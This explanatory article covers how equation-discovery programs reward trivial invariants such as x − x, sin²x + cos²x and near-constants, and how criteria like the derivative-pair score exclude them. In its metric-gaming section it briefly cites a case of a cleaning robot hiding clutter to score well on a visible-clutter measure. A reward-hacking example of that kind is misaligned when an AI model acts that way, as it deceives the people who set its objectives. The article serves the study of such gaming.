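# Trivial invariants in automated equation discovery, and how to write objectives that exclude them

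## Invariants, equation search and fitness functions

Automated equation discovery uses computer programs to find formulas that describe measured data. Some of these programs look for conserved quantities, or invariants, which are combinations of the measured variables that stay constant while the variables themselves change. The total energy of a frictionless pendulum is one example. Physicists value invariants because each one limits what a system can do next. But many formulas are constant for reasons unrelated to the system. The standard example of these trivial invariants is sin²x + cos²x. A program that scores formulas only by how constant they are cannot reliably favor the energy over a trivial invariant. People who set objectives for AI research agents (AI systems that propose, run and report research steps with little human direction) face a related problem.

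Equation discovery programs have treated constancy as the sign of a law since early in the field's history. BACON, which the cognitive scientist Patrick Langley developed in the late 1970s, took in columns of numbers, such as the orbital periods and distances of the planets, and combined them by multiplying and dividing. Quanta Magazine's *Powerful 'Machine Scientists' Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data* recounts that it could stop when some combination had the same value for every planet. The square of the period divided by the cube of the distance does, which is Kepler's third law. Products and ratios of two separate columns are seldom constant by accident, but a program that can also use subtraction, sines and adjustable numbers can easily produce constant expressions.

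### States, trajectories and invariants

A weight on a spring, sliding without friction, is enough to fix the terms. Let x be its distance from the rest position and v its velocity, in units that make the mass and the stiffness of the spring both equal to 1. The pair (x, v) is the state of the system. Two rules govern how the state changes, with a prime standing for the rate of change over time:

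x' = v
v' = −x

The first rule only restates the definition of velocity. The second describes the spring's force, which pulls back harder the further out the weight is. Newton's law for the spring is a single equation about acceleration, but treating velocity as a separate variable turns it into two simpler equations. *AI Poincaré 2.0* (Liu, Madhavan and Tegmark, 2022) points out that the same method works for higher-order equations in general.

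If the weight is released from rest at x = 2, its state (x, v) starts at (2, 0), passes through (0, −2), (−2, 0) and (0, 2), and returns to (2, 0). This sequence of states is a trajectory, and on a plot of v against x it is a circle of radius 2. A release from x = 1 gives a circle of radius 1. The energy is x²/2 (stored in the spring) plus v²/2 (in the motion), so it is proportional to x² + v², the squared radius, which is 4 everywhere on the first circle and 1 everywhere on the second. An invariant is a function of the state that keeps one value along each trajectory. The value can differ between trajectories, as *Discovering New Interpretable Conservation Laws as Sparse Invariants* (Liu, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) mentions in a footnote. This difference distinguishes x² + v² from the number 4, which is the same on every trajectory.

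Nobody has to follow the weight round its circle to test a candidate F. The gradient of F, written ∇F, is the pair of its slopes in the x and v directions, an arrow pointing the way F rises fastest. By the chain rule, F changes along the motion at the rate

dF/dt = (∂F/∂x)·x' + (∂F/∂v)·v' = ∇F · (x', v')

and F is an invariant exactly when this is zero at every state. Put geometrically, the gradient has to be at right angles to the direction of motion. Adriazola, Kevrekidis and colleagues (2026), in *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws*, state the condition for any number of variables and use this same oscillator as one of their test cases. For F = x² + v² the gradient is (2x, 2v) and the motion is (v, −x), so

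2x·v + 2v·(−x) = 0

which is the familiar fact that a circle's radius meets its tangent at a right angle. Change the candidate to x² + 2v² and the sum becomes 2xv − 4xv = −2xv. That is zero only where x or v is zero, so the candidate fails.

The constant function F = 7 satisfies this condition because its gradient is (0, 0), which makes the product zero at every state. The result doesn't depend on x' or v', so F = 7 would also pass for a planet or the weather. The condition is exact, but a formula that contains no information about the system can still meet it. This is why Adriazola and colleagues speak of "nonconstant" laws when they describe what a system has or lacks.

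A numerical version of the test has a second flaw. If a program measures how far ∇F · (x', v') is from zero, multiplying the failed candidate x² + 2v² by 0.001 cuts its error a thousandfold without changing its level curves. Adriazola and colleagues fix this by dividing out the lengths of both vectors, which leaves the squared cosine of the angle between them. This value does not depend on scale, and a constant F now produces zero divided by zero instead of a perfect score.

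Whether a system has an invariant also depends on the region of states tested. In the system x' = x, y' = y, every state moves straight away from the origin, so the ratio y/x is an invariant on a box to the right of the origin, but the system has no nonconstant invariant over the whole plane. More generally, the flow-box theorem ensures that a system of d variables has d − 1 independent invariants in a small enough neighbourhood of any state that is not at rest. An invariant that holds only over a small patch of data is therefore weak evidence of a law.

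Everything so far assumes that the equations of motion are available, as they are in *AI Poincaré 2.0*. It includes a search that lists formulas from short to long and rejects a formula as soon as its scaled gradient test differs from zero by more than 0.0001 at any of ten test states. A program that has only measurements cannot do this directly, so it usually evaluates the candidate at every recorded state and measures how much the value varies. *From Data to Laws* (2026), a benchmark of such programs, defines the task as minimising the candidate's variance over time along each trajectory. A constant such as 7 has zero variance, so it achieves the minimum.

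### Equations with and without a target

Most equation search deals with an easier problem, finding an explicit equation of the form y = f(x). The researcher chooses the variable y that the formula must predict, and the error is the gap between the predicted and measured y. A trivial constant formula scores badly on this measure if y varies. Suppose y is the oscillator's acceleration, which equals −x. On the circle of radius 2, the formula "acceleration = 0" is off by |x| at every point, and its mean squared error over a cycle is 2, while the correct formula has an error of 0.

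An implicit equation, f(x, y) = 0, relates the variables without giving any one of them as a function of the others. Schmidt and Lipson (2010) use the circle as an example in *Symbolic Regression of Implicit Equations*. The equation x² + y² − r² = 0 describes the whole curve, while the explicit version needs a square root with both signs because most values of x correspond to two values of y. Setting any invariant equal to its value on a trajectory gives an implicit equation, such as x² + v² − 4 = 0 for the weight released at 2.

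Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, ran both kinds of search on the same solar system data. With the gravitational force F as the target, their program returned F = m(4π²/T²)R, where m is a planet's mass, T its period and R its distance from the sun. With no target, it returned T²/R³ = constant, which is Kepler's law again.

When there is no target, the obvious measure of error is the average distance of f from zero across the data points. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) define this score in *Advancing Symbolic Discovery on Unsupervised Data* and observe that the space of formulas is dense with candidates, such as x − x, that get a perfect score while describing nothing. The formula 0, which had an error of 2 in the acceleration task, has an error of 0 under this measure.

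Schmidt and Lipson want an implicit equation to hold at the points in the dataset and also to exclude all other points in space. A score that uses only the data points tests whether the equation holds there. Testing whether it excludes other points is hard, because measurements record what a system did and contain no examples of what it cannot do. They give the example of a jet engine monitor, which typically has to learn from sensor readings of intact engines alone and then raise an alarm at readings unlike any of them.

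### Symbolic regression

Ordinary regression fits the numbers in a form chosen beforehand, such as the slope and intercept of a straight line. Symbolic regression searches over the form too. Desmond (2025) explains in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* that this makes the search space far larger and leaves no smooth path through it. A slope can go from 2 to 2.1, but nothing lies between a plus sign and a sine, so the standard methods of improving an answer in small steps don't apply to the choice of operators.

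Many programs store a formula as a tree. For x² + v² the tree has a plus sign at the top, two multiplication signs below it, and x, x, v and v at the ends. The most common way to search among trees imitates natural selection. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes the version inside PySR, an open-source program. Without its refinements the loop runs roughly like this:

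1. Generate a population of short random formulas, such as 3.2 + x.
2. Draw a few of them and score each with the fitness function, the rule that turns a formula's performance on the data into a number.
3. Take the best of the few (usually; a little randomness helps) and alter a copy of it. Mutation changes one part of a tree, say a plus into a times. Crossover swaps branches between two trees.
4. Put the new formula in the place of an old one and go back to step 2, until time runs out or some formula is accurate enough.

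PySR also tunes the constants in each formula and simplifies the algebra, but it simplifies only occasionally, because Cranmer wants to keep expressions that could lead to better ones. For example, x·x − x·x equals zero, so simplifying would erase it, but if it is kept, the next mutation might turn it into x·x − x·y, which could be a step towards a good formula. Disguised zeros are therefore common in this kind of search. They score badly and die out when the formula has to predict a varying target, but they score best when the objective is to minimize distance from zero.

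Apart from choosing the variables and operators, the researcher specifies the purpose of the search mainly through the fitness function. A better source of formulas finds high-scoring ones sooner, but the fitness function still determines which formulas score highly. In *LLM-ODE* (2026), Ziaei Bideh and Gryak replaced random mutation and crossover with a language model, which receives eight earlier formulas sorted from worst to best and proposes three new ones. This method searched more efficiently than the classical one on 91 systems. Its fitness function was an ordinary one with a target, the mean squared error against the measured rates of change.

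Accuracy alone is a poor guide even when the search has a target. As Desmond notes, a polynomial of degree N − 1 can pass exactly through N data points, but such a curve is usually badly wrong away from them. Programs therefore also measure complexity, most simply as the number of nodes in the tree (seven for x² + v² as drawn above), and return the most accurate formula at each level of complexity. When plotted, these formulas form a trade-off curve called the Pareto front. For each formula on the front, no other formula is better on one measure and at least as good on the other.

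A sharp drop in error along the curve can mark the correct formula. Desmond ran six programs on 100,000 noise-free points from a function that the programs had to identify. In the results from Desmond's own program, which tries every formula up to a size limit, the error dropped sharply at complexity 7, where the formula was the standard normal density that had generated the data. Of the other five programs, only Operon found this function, in a needlessly long form at complexity 11. Exact laws also appeared at a sharp drop in the pendulum and spring experiments of Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*. When there is no sharp drop, someone has to pick a point on the curve, and Desmond thinks the customary ways of picking have "no rigorous justification".

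Pressure towards short formulas favours trivial ones. The expression x − x has three nodes and x² + v² − 4 has nine, so if both count as perfectly accurate, the trade-off curve keeps the first and drops the second.

### Metric gaming

Metric gaming means scoring well on a measure without having the property it is meant to measure. The success of x − x under the distance-from-zero score is a very clear example. The term does not imply intention. A mutation changes a symbol at random, the fitness function scores the resulting formula, and the program copies the formulas that score better. No step involves a model of the researcher or an aim to deceive. An exhaustive search using the same score would also rank the formula 0 first, so the problem is not caused by evolutionary search.

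People who work with evolutionary programs have long known this. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand stories. One of its four categories is "misspecified fitness functions", where experimenters ask for something other than what they intended. The paper says evolution "lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity", but it finds the loopholes anyway. A sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), adds 26 cases from across machine learning, including systems built on language models. In its introductory example, a cleaning robot scored on how little clutter is visible could end up hiding things in the wrong cabinets.

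Equation search is a good place to study the problem because researchers often know the right answer in advance. For example, some of the simulated systems in *From Data to Laws* have an exact invariant to compare with the program's formula. A few lines of algebra can then prove that a high-scoring formula is trivial, whereas in most other settings, deciding whether a program has gamed its metric depends on someone's judgement of what the metric was for.

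## What makes an invariant trivial, and how direct criteria reward it

A formula can pass a test of constancy in at least five ways without being a useful discovery. The weight on a spring illustrates each one. It is released from x = 2, so its state (x, v) moves around a circle of radius 2.

### Five kinds of empty or unhelpful constant

Identities are the plainest case. sin²x + cos²x equals 1 for every number x, so it is 1 for the spring, for a planet and for a column of telephone numbers. Schmidt and Lipson's 2009 paper pairs it with a less familiar example, which in two variables reads x + 4.56 − yx/y. The y's cancel, then the x's, and 4.56 is left. A variance score rates this formula as perfect. A distance-from-zero score does not, because the formula is 4.56 away from zero everywhere. (Their 2010 chapter lists it among formulas that are zero everywhere, which is a slip.)

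Near-constants vary, but only slightly. One of Schmidt and Lipson's examples is 1/(1000 + x²). On the circle of radius 2, x² runs from 0 to 4, so the formula falls from 0.001000 to 0.000996, a change of 0.4 percent. Its values are also close to zero, so it does well on both scores. Replacing the 1000 with a million makes it do better still. A bigger number always improves the score, so no near-constant is the best one, and a search that tunes its constants can keep increasing that number.

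Some formulas are constant only on the sample. Suppose the program has four records of the spring: (2, 0), (0, −2), (−2, 0) and (0, 2). The product xv is zero at all four, but halfway along the curve between the first two, at about (1.41, −1.41), it is −2. More data would rule out xv, but Ruijter (2017), in *Symbolic Regression of Implicit Functions*, shows how to construct such a formula for any number of points. Ruijter writes the tangent line to the curve at each data point as an expression that is zero along that line, then multiplies the expressions together. For the four states here the result is (x² − 4)(v² − 4). It is zero at every recorded state, and its gradient there is at right angles to the motion, as a true invariant's would be, so a test that compares slopes on the sample won't reject it either. The formula needs one factor per data point, however, and Ruijter concludes that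 a program should not accept very long expressions.

An invariant can also be trivial because it repeats one already found. The square, cube and sine of the energy are all invariants, but anyone who knows the energy can compute them. Comparing gradients reveals this redundancy, which a symbol-by-symbol comparison of the formulas misses. The gradient of (x² + v²)² is 2(x² + v²) times the gradient of x² + v², so the two gradients point the same way at every state. Invariants are functionally independent when none of their gradients is a linear combination of the others, and the number of independent gradients is the number of different invariants in a list. *AI Poincaré 2.0* relies on this test. In a summary of the paper, IAIFI, an American institute for AI and fundamental physics, suggests using the test in other machine learning tasks where redundant outputs count as a failure.

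The last kind is a true invariant that has the same value throughout the sample. If every run starts from rest at x = 2, then x² + v² is 4 in every row of the data. The program ought to find this invariant, but its recorded values are indistinguishable from the constant 4. The problem is in the experiment, and adding one run released from x = 1 would fix it. A rule that rejects every formula with a single value over the whole dataset would reject this one too. Averages that a system conserves can look trivial for the same reason.

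The table shows what these formulas do on two circles. The figures are illustrative arithmetic and come from no source.

| Formula | On the circle of radius 2 | On the circle of radius 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| sin²x + cos²x | 1 | 1 |
| 1/(1000 + x²) | 0.000996 to 0.001000 | 0.000999 to 0.001000 |
| xv | −2 to 2 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| (x² + v²)² | 16 | 1 |
| x² + v² | 4 | 1 |
| 1/(1000 + x² + v²) | 0.000996 | 0.000999 |

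### What a formula rules out

The bottom row of the table, 1/(1000 + x² + v²), is a hard case. It is an exact function of the energy, since subtracting 1000 from its reciprocal gives x² + v². But it changes by only 0.3 percent from one circle to the other, so a definition of triviality based on the size of a formula's variation would reject it.

A better test is to set each formula equal to its value on the data and check which states satisfy the equation. Only states on the circle of radius 2 satisfy 1/(1000 + x² + v²) = 1/1004, so this equation excludes nearly all states and the formula isn't trivial. Every state in the plane satisfies sin²x + cos²x = 1, which is trivial because, like any identity, it excludes no state.

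The expression 1/(1000 + x²) varies along the circle, so the claim that it is exactly constant is false rather than empty. The claim becomes empty when a tolerance lets it pass. If a program accepts any value within 1 percent of 0.001, every state with x between about −3.2 and 3.2 passes, whatever its velocity.

The tolerance therefore must not penalize formulas for having small values, but it must still exclude false invariants. One way to set it is to calculate how much measurement error changes the formula's value. As an illustration, if the instruments locate the weight to within 0.01, then at x = 2 the error shifts x² + v² by about 0.04. The two circles differ by 3, which is 75 times as much. The same error shifts 1/(1000 + x² + v²) by about 0.00000004, and the circles differ by about 0.000003, again 75 times as much. The large constant shrinks the variation and the error together, so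 the circles remain as easy to tell apart. For 1/(1000 + x²), the change along a single circle is about 100 times the error, so by this measure the formula is far from constant.

Philosophers of science call what a statement rules out its empirical content. Karl Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, describes four ways to test a theory. One checks its internal consistency, and the other three match the problems above fairly well. Examining the theory's logical form shows whether it is "for example, tautological", which catches identities without any data. Comparing it with other theories shows whether it would be an advance, and the square of the energy fails this test. The fourth way is to test the theory's empirical applications, for which Popper wants predictions that do not already follow from current theory, and the formula xv = 0 fails this test at the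 next measurement.

Popper also proposes that no procedure in science should protect a statement against falsification. A fixed tolerance breaks this rule because it lets 1/(1000 + x²) pass despite data that would otherwise refute it.

Particle physics uses conservation laws to rule out reactions. *Systematic Induction and Parsimony of Phenomenological Conservation Laws* describes how physicists sometimes postulate a conserved quantity to explain why certain reactions are never observed. The article presents a program that derives such laws from lists of observed and unobserved reactions, and tries it on the historical data behind the discovery of strangeness, one of these quantities. A trivial invariant is also easy to construct here, because if every particle is assigned 0, the total is the same before and after any reaction.

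The slides *Evidence for Conservation Laws and Particle Families* define a standard that excludes trivial invariants. A set of conservation principles is maximally strict if it forbids as many unobserved reactions as possible while still allowing the observed ones. This standard risks forbidding reactions that may occur but have not been observed yet. According to a theorem in the slides, with n known particles, the strict method eventually reaches a set of principles that fits the facts, and it changes its predictions at most n times on the way. *An Algorithmic Proof That The Family Conservation Laws Are Optimal* (Schulte and Drew, 2013) reports a program that searches for quantities conserved in every reaction on its list and rediscovers four that physicists already used: the baryon, electron, muon and tau numbers.

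Programs that work on reactions have an advantage here because someone can list the reactions that might have happened and count how many a law forbids, whereas recorded trajectories don't come with a list of alternatives.

What a formula excludes also depends on which variables were measured. When Schmidt and Lipson's 2009 program received only position data for a pendulum, it returned the equation of a circle, X² + Y² = L², where X and Y are the bob's horizontal and vertical positions and L is the length of the rod. The equation is correct and informative, because the rod holds the bob at a fixed distance from the pivot. If the same pendulum is described by its angle θ, with X = L sin θ and Y = −L cos θ, the equation becomes sin²θ + cos²θ = 1. This is an identity, true for every θ, because the description by angle already includes the rod's constraint.

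Identities can also be useful inside a formula. In the same experiments, without cosine among the available operations, the search found the identity cos θ = sin(θ + π/2), which let it write a cosine as a shifted sine.

### Six direct criteria and what evolved

A direct criterion depends only on a candidate's values or zeros on the data. Schmidt and Lipson list six in the 2010 chapter, all of which caused problems. Most of them address a flaw in a simpler one.

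The simplest criterion is the distance-from-zero score, and evolution went to x − x and its relatives almost at once.

One amendment requires the formula to be zero near the data and to grow with distance from it. This rules out x − x, but it also rules out correct laws. A pendulum's energy involves the cosine of its angle, so adding a full turn to the angle leaves the energy unchanged, and the correct equation is zero again far from the data. Another amendment requires the formula to be zero on the data but to have a non-zero derivative there. Identities fail this because their derivatives are all zero. But 0.001x passes, because its derivative is 0.001 and its values stay within 0.002 of zero on the circle of radius 2. If the requirement applies to each variable separately, the correct equation x² + v² − 4 = 0 fails wherever x or v is zero. Schmidt and Lipson comment only that both amendments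 place too many constraints on the equations, and they give no examples of what evolved, so the pendulum and 0.001x are illustrations rather than their results.

The simplification test was a more natural idea. If the trouble is formulas that reduce to zero, simplify each candidate first and reject it when nothing is left. Schmidt and Lipson added a quick symbolic simplification of this sort, and evolution always converged on identities more complex than their test could recognise. One was

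(x − 1) − (x² − 2x + 1)/(x − 1)

which is zero because x² − 2x + 1 is (x − 1)². Others were 1 − sin²x − cos²x and cos²(x³) + sin²(x³) − 1.

This was bound to happen, because all identities of this kind have a perfect score and the simplifier deletes only the ones it recognises. The search then copies and varies the survivors, so in effect it finds gaps in the simplifier. Programmers can close a gap by adding a rule, for instance that sin²u + cos²u is 1 for any expression u. That rule removes an infinite family of identities but leaves others, such as sin 2x − 2 sin x cos x. Adding more rules makes the surviving identities longer and harder for a person to spot, which may be worse than having x − x at the top, where the problem is obvious.

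A simplifier uses algebra to detect identities, but evaluating a formula at a single state far from the data is usually enough. An identity is zero everywhere, however it is written, so it cannot satisfy the criterion that rewards a formula for being zero on the data and non-zero at a random point away from it.

The search instead evolved near-constants. The chapter's example is 1/(100 + x)², which stays between about 0.00009 and 0.00011 for x between −4 and 4. That is close enough to zero to score well, although the expression is enormous near x = −100. Another example is 1/(1 + x²), which would suit data far from x = 0. Ruijter describes the general pattern as a formula that spikes near the test point and is almost zero everywhere else.

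The criterion did lead to formulas that exclude some states. For example, 1/(100 + x)² excludes a strip around x = −100, where no measurement would fall. But it doesn't exclude the centre of the circle, where its value is 0.0001, in the middle of its range on the circle. The correct equation excludes every state off the curve, including the centre. A test at a handful of distant points can't distinguish these two kinds of exclusion, because it only requires a formula to be non-zero at those points.

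The sixth criterion uses the curve that a formula describes instead of the formula's values. The program solves the candidate equation numerically and measures the distance from each data point to the nearest solution. This is much closer to what the researchers wanted, because an identity doesn't describe any particular curve. But the method is slow, since every evaluation needs an iterative calculation. Many candidates also have no solutions to measure from. The formula 1/x², for example, never reaches zero. Schmidt and Lipson therefore modified the procedure to find the local minimum of the formula's absolute value near each data point, then add the distance from the data point to that minimum and the absolute value there.

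This version found straight lines such as x + y = 0. It found the correct equation of a circle once, but not repeatably. Most runs got stuck on formulas that fit part of the data, such as 1/(x + a) − b − y, which can follow the left and bottom sides of a circle. To improve on such a formula, a mutation would have to fit the rest of the circle while still fitting the original part, which rarely happened.

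This failure differs from the others. A curve that follows half a circle is not trivial, because it excludes most of the plane, but it does not fit the other half of the data. The identities and near-constants scored best because the criterion measured the wrong thing. With the numerical solver, the criterion was roughly right, but the search could not optimize it.

### The comparison on a circle

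Schmidt and Lipson then compared direct methods with their own alternative, which scores a formula by whether the slopes it implies match the slopes in the data. On the circle, the alternative found the correct equation in 20 of 20 trials, each in under a minute. The direct methods found it in none of 20 trials of an hour each. Their best result was

a/(x² + b) − y − c = 0

where a, b and c are constants. Solved for y, this is a bell-shaped hump. It gives one value of y for each x, so it can follow the top of a circle or the bottom but not both.

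The gap is too large to be luck. Zero successes in 20 hour-long trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14 percent per trial, at 95 percent confidence, while the derivative method succeeded every time in less than a sixtieth of the time. But the same two people designed both sides of the comparison and were arguing for the derivative method. They had more reason to tune it than to spend weeks on the numerical solver, which they concede "may be a workable approach with more sophistication".

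The chapter also omits details that a reader would need to repeat the comparison. It does not specify which direct methods ran in the 20 trials. It lists the available operations as addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine and cosine, but the best direct result contains a division, so either the list is incomplete or the direct runs used a different one.

This matters little for most of the criteria, because the case against them rests on algebra that holds for any programmer and any computer. For example, x − x gets a perfect distance-from-zero score, and 1/(100 + x)² is small near x = 0. The case against the numerical solver rests on the experiment and is much weaker.

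### Tautologies in BACON and ABACUS

Earlier discovery programs also ran into tautologies, and some dealt with them while building formulas, before any scoring. *Integrating Quantitative and Qualitative Discovery* (Falkenhainer and Michalski, 1986) describes ABACUS, which combined measured variables step by step to find an expression whose values were constant. Three checks limited the steps. A units rule blocked adding or subtracting quantities with incompatible units, such as metres and seconds. A redundancy check, also used in the BACON programs, rewrote every formula in a standard form, as a sum of products, so that equivalent formulas came out identical. A tautology check blocked any step in which something cancelled, such as multiplying a/b by bc, which cancels b. Falkenhainer and Michalski feared that without this check the program would soon produce an expression equal to 1 "for any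 data given".

So a symbolic check worked for ABACUS but failed for Schmidt and Lipson, seemingly because the two searches used different kinds of formulas. ABACUS built products, quotients, and sums and differences of powers. Such expressions have a standard form, and cancellation in them is easy to detect. Schmidt and Lipson's search had sines and cosines, whose identities do not show up as cancellations.

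ABACUS could have produced those too, because its users could define new input variables as functions of old ones. If a user had supplied sin x and cos x as separate columns, ABACUS might well have squared and added them, and none of the three checks would have rejected the result.

*Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Zytkow, 1988) describes a subtler tautology in BACON's work on Black's law, which gives the final temperature of a mixture of two substances that start at different temperatures. BACON keeps water as the first substance and varies the second. Three of the numbers in its fitted equations, j, k and l, change with the second substance. A name like "mercury" can't go into an equation, so BACON creates a number c for each substance and bases its values on j. (c is the specific heat, 1.0 for water, 0.0332 for mercury and 0.456 for ethyl alcohol.) The program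 then finds a linear relation between c and j, which is tautological because c's values were based on j.

The values of c and j lie on a straight line because c came from j, so Langley and Zytkow call this relation tautological. But c also lies on a straight line with k, and on another with l. Nothing guaranteed these relations, so they "have empirical content". Next, BACON changes the first substance from water to mercury. The values of j change, but the old values of c still lie on a straight line with them. This time the relation between c and j is a discovery, because c came from the earlier experiments.

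The equation linking c and j has the same form in both cases, but it was uninformative on the data that supplied c and informative on later data. No simplifier could have detected this difference, because it depends on where the numbers came from. Ruijter's product of tangent lines has a similar defect, since its factors come from the data points it then fits.

BACON had no general guard against coincidence. One of its rules was, roughly, to assume that a quantity that is nearly constant over a number of observations always has that value. Schaffer (1990), in *A Proven Domain-Independent Scientific Function-Finding Algorithm*, tested how well this works on real measurements. He collected 100 cases from early volumes of the *Physical Review*, each with one to four tables of two variables for which a physicist had proposed a formula, and ran a reimplementation of BACON on them. As he loosened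 the program's tolerance, the number of correct answers rose from less than 1 to about 38, but over a very wide range of settings it gave roughly one wrong answer for every right one.

Schaffer's own program considered only seven forms of equation, plus the answer "no relationship". It reported a formula only after checks such as whether it fitted clearly better than its close rivals. It got 31.5 cases right, with partial credit allowed, and gave about one wrong answer for every three right ones. An answer counted as right if it agreed with the original physicist, who could have been mistaken, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been good. Limiting the search to seven forms instead of an infinite space did little harm, and judging the candidates better cut the number of wrong answers per right answer by about two thirds. In a later article Schaffer complained that research had concentrated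 on the search and treated the evaluation of candidate laws as trivial.

### Coincidental invariants in human science

People also report trivial invariants. Schmidt and Lipson remarked in 2009 that "many published invariant quantities have turned out to be coincidental", citing only a 2005 article in *Science* about the life histories of animals and plants. The biologists who wrote it, Nee, Colegrave and colleagues, restated their argument a year later in *Response to Comment on "The Illusion of Invariant Quantities in Life Histories"*, a reply to their critics.

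An invariant in this field is a ratio of two traits that is supposed to be the same in different species, such as weight at weaning divided by adult weight. To find one, biologists plotted the logarithm of one trait against the logarithm of the other and looked for a slope of 1, preferably with a high R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. A constant ratio gives a slope of 1, but Nee and colleagues object that a slope of 1 doesn't show that the ratio is constant, and that anyone can construct wildly varying ratios that pass the test.

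The arithmetic is short. Let m be the adult weight and let the weaning weight be w = cm, where the fraction c is random and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Then

ln w = ln m + ln c

which is a line of slope 1 with ln c as scatter. The variance of ln c is 1. If the species range from tiny to huge, so that ln m has a variance of, say, 9, then R² is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. The line accounts for 90 percent of the variation, and the ratio is as far from constant as a fraction between 0 and 1 can reasonably be. The high score comes from the spread of body sizes. Nee and colleagues quote a monograph that drew the faulty inference for 17 stocks of tuna and mackerel, concluding from a slope of 1 that a ratio of two traits was constant at 1.7.

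This is metric gaming with no program involved, since a community of scientists adopted a test of constancy that random numbers can pass and then built theory on the results. The example only partly supports the 2009 remark, because the slope of 1 follows from how the two traits are related, so "coincidental" is not quite the right word. Savage, White and colleagues (2006) replied in *Comment on "The Illusion of Invariant Quantities in Life Histories"* that the critics had confused two definitions of invariance and used a random model that does not match the observed data.

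The two definitions bear on whether "trivial" depends on purpose. Under the first, a ratio is invariant if it shows no systematic trend, for example with adult weight, even if it varies widely between species. Under the second, the ratio must stay within tight limits. Nee and colleagues accept that the logarithmic plots can detect the absence of a trend, but they don't find it remarkable that weaning weight should be a random multiple of adult weight. Only tight limits would interest them. Savage and colleagues evidently value the looser kind of invariant more.

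Purpose matters, and Popper allows for it when he says that the rules of method depend on the aim a scientist has chosen. It determines which exclusions are worth having and which are already known, but not whether a formula excludes anything. A ratio with no trend rules out a trend, and whether that deserves publication depends on whether anyone had reason to expect one. By contrast, sin²θ + cos²θ = 1 holds for every angle, so nobody could have expected the pendulum's angle to violate it.

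## The derivative-pair criterion

Schmidt and Lipson's alternative to the direct criteria, the derivative-pair criterion, compares slopes instead of values. As the weight on the spring moves round its circle, each small change in velocity comes with a definite change in position. A formula that contains both variables also implies how one must change with the other if the formula is to stay constant. The criterion scores the formula by how closely this implied slope matches the slope in the data.

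### Deriving the score for two variables

The score is a rearrangement of the condition for an invariant:

(∂f/∂x)·x' + (∂f/∂v)·v' = 0

Moving the second term to the right and dividing both sides by v' and by ∂f/∂x gives

x'/v' = −(∂f/∂v)/(∂f/∂x)

The left side comes from the data. It is the change in position per unit change in velocity, or dx/dv, and a program estimates it by dividing one measured rate of change by the other. The right side comes from the candidate and needs only calculus. (Schmidt and Lipson's printed formula omits the minus sign.) The program takes the difference between the two sides at each of N recorded states and averages:

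score = −(1/N) · Σ log(1 + |difference|)

A perfect formula scores 0 and all others score below 0. The criterion uses a logarithm because dx/dv becomes very large wherever v' is close to zero. A difference of 100 at one such state adds only 4.6 to the sum, whereas a squared error would add 10,000.

Time cancels in the ratio, so the data do not have to be in time order. Schmidt and Lipson shuffled their datasets, estimated each slope by fitting a plane or a simple curved surface to neighbouring points, and recovered the same equations.

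The table applies the criterion at two states on the circle of radius 2, where the true slope is −v/x. The figures are illustrative calculations, not taken from any source.

| Formula | dx/dv at (1.2, 1.6) | dx/dv at (1.6, −1.2) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | −1.33 | 0.75 | |
| x² + v² | −1.33 | 0.75 | 0 |
| x² − v | 0.42 | 0.31 | −0.69 |
| 1/(100 + x²) | 0 | 0 | −0.70 |
| 5 | 0/0 | 0/0 | undefined |

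For x² + v², the partial derivatives are 2x and 2v, so the formula implies a slope of −2v/2x, which is exactly −v/x. For x² − v, they are 2x and −1, so the implied slope is 1/(2x). This slope misses the data by 1.75 at the first state and 0.44 at the second. Adding 1 to each error and taking natural logarithms gives 1.01 and 0.36, which average 0.69.

The near-constant 1/(100 + x²) does not contain v, so its derivative with respect to v is zero and the implied slope is zero everywhere. It can stay constant only if the position stays fixed while the velocity changes, and the weight does not move that way. Replacing the 100 with a million would improve the score under a direct criterion, but here it leaves the slope at zero and the score at −0.70.

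Multiplying a formula by 0.001 doesn't help either, because both derivatives shrink by the same factor and their ratio stays the same. The same cancellation handles the hard case of 1/(1000 + x² + v²), the function of the energy that barely varies. Its derivatives are 2x and 2v, each multiplied by −1/(1000 + x² + v²)². This common factor cancels, leaving −v/x, so the formula gets a perfect score. The criterion still rejects 1/(1000 + x²), which varies just as little.

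Because of the same cancellation, the criterion cannot distinguish the energy from its square. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, note that any differentiable function of the energy passes, and suggest that the limit on formula size may steer the search to the energy itself. Added constants also disappear, so x² + v² and x² + v² − 4 score the same. A program that needs the implicit equation has to find the 4 in a separate step, for which Ruijter uses the formula's average value over the data.

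### Zero divided by zero

The constant 5 satisfies the original condition, but both of its derivatives are zero, so dividing them gives 0/0 and no score. The criterion therefore excludes constants and identities only if the program handles 0/0 correctly.

In the supplement to their 2009 paper, Schmidt and Lipson discard a data sample when "the denominator is precisely zero". This is harmless if the denominator is the measured v'. But if the rule also covers the candidate's ∂f/∂x, a constant would have every sample discarded, and a program with no errors to add up may well report a total of 0, the best possible score. The same would happen to the formula f = v, since its derivative with respect to x is zero everywhere.

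A safe program discards a sample only where the data's denominator is zero. If the candidate's denominator is zero anywhere else, the program treats it as a failure. This rule does not penalize the correct law, because for x² + v² the derivative 2x is zero only where v' = −x is also zero. The test for zero also needs a small tolerance. Because of rounding, an identity such as x + 4.56 − vx/v may have computed derivatives of around 10⁻¹⁷ instead of zero, and the ratio of two rounding errors can be any number.

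When Ruijter validates a finished formula, he skips points where both derivatives are zero, and gives the formula the worst possible score if this removes more than 5 percent of the data. Bingo, NASA's open-source symbolic regression library, currently scores the angle between a formula's gradient and the motion, and lets users require a minimum number of non-zero terms in the product of the two, according to its documentation, *bingo.symbolic_regression package*. For the spring, those terms are (∂f/∂x)·x' and (∂f/∂v)·v'. A constant has none, 1/(100 + x²) has one and the energy has two, so a minimum of two excludes the first two formulas and keeps the energy. Xia and Zhang do something similar without derivatives, by adding a penalty to a variance score when a formula is insensitive to one of its variables.

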